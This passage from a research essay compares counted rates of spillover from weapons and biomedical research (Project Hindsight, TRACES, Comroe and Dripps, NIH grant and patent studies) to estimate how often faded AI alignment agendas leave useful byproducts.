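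Reading a sample of the citing papers would give a much better estimate. For each faded agenda, someone could randomly sample 50 citing papers not written by its founders and check whether each one builds on the result or only mentions it. If 10 of the 50 built on it, the estimated share would be 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. The grade 2 cut-off doesn't require even that much precision, because a few clear cases of outside use would be enough.

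## Counted rates of spillover in other sciences

Weapons research and medicine have far more finished projects than alignment does, and people have been counting their results since the 1960s. The counts differ widely, mainly because some researchers traced results back to earlier research while others followed groups of projects forward.

### Weapons and inventions traced backwards

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know what it had gained by paying for research. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of scientists and engineers studied the histories of 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, including several missiles, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. The teams looked for components that depended on new knowledge and traced each one back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the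 work that first showed it was feasible. They documented 710 events, excluding any from before the end of the Second World War.

Of these events, 91% were technology and 9% were science. Undirected research, meaning small projects outside any agency's practical programme, accounted for 0.2%, or one or two events.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a response. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas). According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the researchers went as far back as the 1850s and classed about 70% of the events as "non-mission" research. Each study's findings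 favoured the kind of research its sponsor funded.

People often attribute the difference to the length of time covered, since non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. By the article's figures, about 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones happened at least 20 years before the innovation. Suppose 70 of 100 events were non-mission and the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented timetable. Someone who looked back only 20 years would find 21 non-mission events and about 19 others, a non-mission share of 53%. Even if all 30 of the others fell within the 20 years, the share would be 41%. A short window could therefore lower the share from 70% to about half, but not close to 0.2%.

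The rest of the gap must come mostly from the choice of innovations and from definitions. Hindsight's teams classed eight important events in the history of the transistor as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had practical aims. Counting those eight as undirected would raise the undirected share to about 1.3%. The two studies also defined science differently. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests that TRACES may have counted some new materials and concepts as non-mission research, while Hindsight counted them as technology. The magazine also criticises Hindsight for giving every event equal weight, so that a step towards the transistor counted the same as a lighter howitzer carriage.

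Hindsight's counting was more consistent than these disputes might suggest. Two teams separately studied the same torpedo, and one found almost 40% more events than the other. The longer list included about 90% of the events on the shorter one, and the two lists gave similar results for costs and sources of funding. The formula used to estimate fish populations from marked fish would make the longer list about 90% complete, but the Hindsight report put it below 70%. The formula's estimate was probably too high because both teams had found the same conspicuous events, just as two lists of alignment agendas will both include the famous ones.

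Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, warned that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from it about the long-term value of undirected research. He also admitted that it had no control group, because the teams had not investigated failed weapons or unused ideas. He thought failure was too hard to define, and gave the example of the Navaho missile, which never entered service but was "a most prolific source of useful technology". This was an odd reason to leave failures out, because if the teams had listed every cancelled missile and searched for useful technology from each, they would have measured the rate of spillover from failed projects directly.

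### The papers behind advances in heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps used the same backward method in 1976. They took ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease and identified 529 key articles that made them possible. They judged that 41% of these articles had no clinical aim at the time and that 62% reported basic research. The 41% looks like strong evidence for byproducts, since it counts work that helped patients without being intended to.

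Funders around the world used the result to defend spending on basic research. But Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reported that Jonathan Grant of RAND, a research organisation, and his colleagues found the method ambiguous. They estimated the share of basic research at 2% to 21%, depending on the definition, and a separate study of the papers cited in clinical guidelines found a share of 8%. According to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, they called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". That paper is sceptical of animal research, so the lower figures help its case.

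Comroe and Dripps started from successes, so even a reliable 41% wouldn't be a success rate, just as the share of safety tools that came from faded agendas isn't a base rate. The 41% amounts to about 217 non-clinical articles that were essential to a later advance. That would be one in ten if scientists had published 2,170 non-clinical articles in total, and one in a thousand if they had published 217,000.

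### A hundred promising discoveries

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed research forward from publication to see what had become of it by October 2002. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading basic science journals for articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and found 101. The shares and 95% Wilson intervals below follow from their counts.

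| Result by October 2002 | Findings | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 19% to 36% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 12% to 28% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| In extensive use | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |

As with the byproduct grades, the choice of cut-off matters a great deal, and here it moves the rate from 27% to 1%.

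About 20 years may have been too short to capture late successes. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years between a basic discovery and the first highly cited study of it in people. But that figure covers only discoveries that led to such a study. Among the 101 findings, those with no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. Late successes would probably raise the rate only moderately, as with neglected papers that suddenly attract citations.

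Some of the other findings may have been good ideas that nobody pursued. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 experimental stroke treatments in which the ones later tested in people had worked no better in animals than the rest. Clinical testing also came about eight times faster when a basic science article had an author who worked in industry. Companies may have joined the projects that already looked most practical, but their employees may also have known how to get a trial started. Similarly, an alignment idea may be more likely to be used if one of its authors works at an AI company.

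These rates are closer to an agenda's chance of success than to its chance of leaving a byproduct. The researchers checked whether the medical use promised in each article arrived, so a failed cancer treatment that later became a standard laboratory chemical would count as a failure. The 5% suggests that research rarely achieves its purpose, even when selected for promise, but the spillover rate among the failures could be higher or lower.

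### Grants that led to patents

The largest count is *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017), which covers 365,380 grants, nearly all of those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. Of these grants, 8.4% are named in at least one patent as having paid for the invention, and 31% produced articles cited in at least one company's patent.

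Outsiders therefore accounted for most of the measurable use. For the same reason, an alignment researcher who asked the founders of faded agendas to list their own tools could miss a lot. The rates were much lower for patents on marketed drugs. Under 1% of grants had such a patent of their own, and 5% produced an article cited in one.

The 31% should be discounted somewhat. Applicants cite earlier work partly to satisfy patent law, so a citation may not mean the inventors learned anything from it. The 112,408 grants in this group also share only 81,462 patents. If each patent's credit were divided among the grants behind it, there would be about 22 patents for every 100 grants awarded. But Li and colleagues counted only direct citations, so they missed research that influenced a patent through a later article, and they couldn't count the people the grants trained.

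They also compared basic and applied research. About 35% of the grants aimed at a disease led to research that a company patent cited, compared with 30% of other grants. Grants for research on human patients did about as well as the rest. This counts against the idea that less practical research makes up for its lower chance of success by leaving more byproducts. But basic research isn't necessarily ambitious, and a grant to study a worm's nervous system may be very likely to succeed.

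### Benefits outside the intended disease

When a grant for research on one disease leads to a patent for another, the patent is a reasonable equivalent of a byproduct. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015; revised 2017; journal version 2019) estimates how common such patents are, using company patents from 1980 to 2012.

Their method depends on how the NIH chooses grants. Each committee of specialists ranks applications in one scientific subject, such as cell signalling, across many diseases. Separate institutes, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then fund the applications assigned to them in order of rank until the money runs out. A cancer project on cell signalling may miss out because other cancer projects happened to rank highly in their own subjects that year. Two areas with equally good applications can therefore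 receive different amounts of money, largely by luck. The researchers compared how many patents followed in each.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.3 more company patents, or about one per $4.3 million. The count includes patents in the same area that don't cite any NIH research. If public money had only replaced research that companies would have done anyway, the total would not have risen. The result is therefore a much better estimate of counterfactual credit than a search for predecessors, although it applies to areas of research and not to individual discoveries.

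Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This is a share of patents, but a funder of alignment research needs to know the share of projects with spillovers. A grant can't have a patent for another disease unless some patent cites its research, so the share of grants with such a patent is at most roughly the 31% from the earlier count. If half of those grants had at least one, the rate would be about 15%. It could be lower if a few grants account for most of the patents.

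### Unplanned results

In a 2015 conference abstract, Sampat and Ohid Yaqub called serendipity "a hypothesis, not a fact" and proposed to test it by comparing the diseases named in NIH grants with those in the resulting papers and drugs. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), by Yaqub, Sampat and two others, does this for papers, covering more than 1.2 million publications from over 90,000 grants awarded between 2008 and 2016. The NIH already sorts its grants into categories of disease and research, and the team trained software to sort the publications in the same way. They found that 70% of the publications had at least one category that was missing from the grant. On average, 40% of a publication's categories were missing from the grant.

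Sorting errors could account for some of the 70%. In a hypothetical case where each paper had five categories and the software got each one wrong 10% of the time, 41% of papers would have at least one error. The 40% average is less sensitive to these errors, because one wrong label doesn't make a whole paper unexpected.

The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* cites this study and two others as evidence that research in one area leads to "advances" in another more than half the time. That claim is too strong, at least for this study, because the software measured only what the papers were about, and a paper on an unplanned subject may be useless. The article also draws on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who described changing course because of chance events, curiosity or failure. Some unexpected papers therefore probably come from failed plans, but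 the published figures don't separate them from papers produced by successful projects that grew.

Horizons' *Unexpected discoveries* reports that applied research produced slightly fewer unexpected findings than basic research, and that calls for proposals on specific topics produced more than open calls. The second result is surprising if one expects researchers with more freedom to make more unexpected findings. One possible reason is that researchers describe their existing interests in whatever terms a call requires and then carry on as before. Open Philanthropy suspected some recipients of the 2015 AI safety grants of doing this.

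### How far the medical rates apply to alignment

Most of the NIH grants had not failed, so 31% is probably too high an estimate for failed grants. Suppose half of the grants achieved their aims and company patents cited research from 45% of those. The rate among the other half would then be about 17%. Nobody knows the real split, and a grant that disproves its hypothesis may still be a success by scientific standards.

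Being cited in a patent is also a lower standard than producing a tool that other researchers use. It is closest to grade 1, though some of the cited articles would certainly reach grade 2. The 5% figure for patents on marketed drugs is a better comparison for grade 3, but even those citations may be incidental to the drug.

The size of the unit has the opposite effect. An alignment agenda can include many grants, papers and researchers, so a rate per medical grant can't be applied to it directly. If an agenda consisted of ten projects that each had an independent 5% chance of leaving something useful, the chance that at least one did so would be 40%. But projects in one agenda share assumptions and often fail together, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 5% and 40%.

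Medical researchers have had far longer than alignment researchers to find uses for their work, and drug companies pay people to look for them. Alignment techniques also have fewer potential users. But a programmer can try a steering vector in an afternoon, while a new drug needs years of trials, so useful alignment tools may spread faster even though fewer people are looking for uses.

A closer comparison would start with NIH grants whose recipients abandoned their original plan. Progress reports could identify some of these, and a random sample of 400 would estimate a rate of about 20% to within roughly 4 percentage points. Researchers could then search for outside uses of each project's methods and data, and do the same for 400 grants that went as planned. If failed grants left useful byproducts nearly as often as successful ones, the middle claim would be considerably more plausible for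 alignment too.
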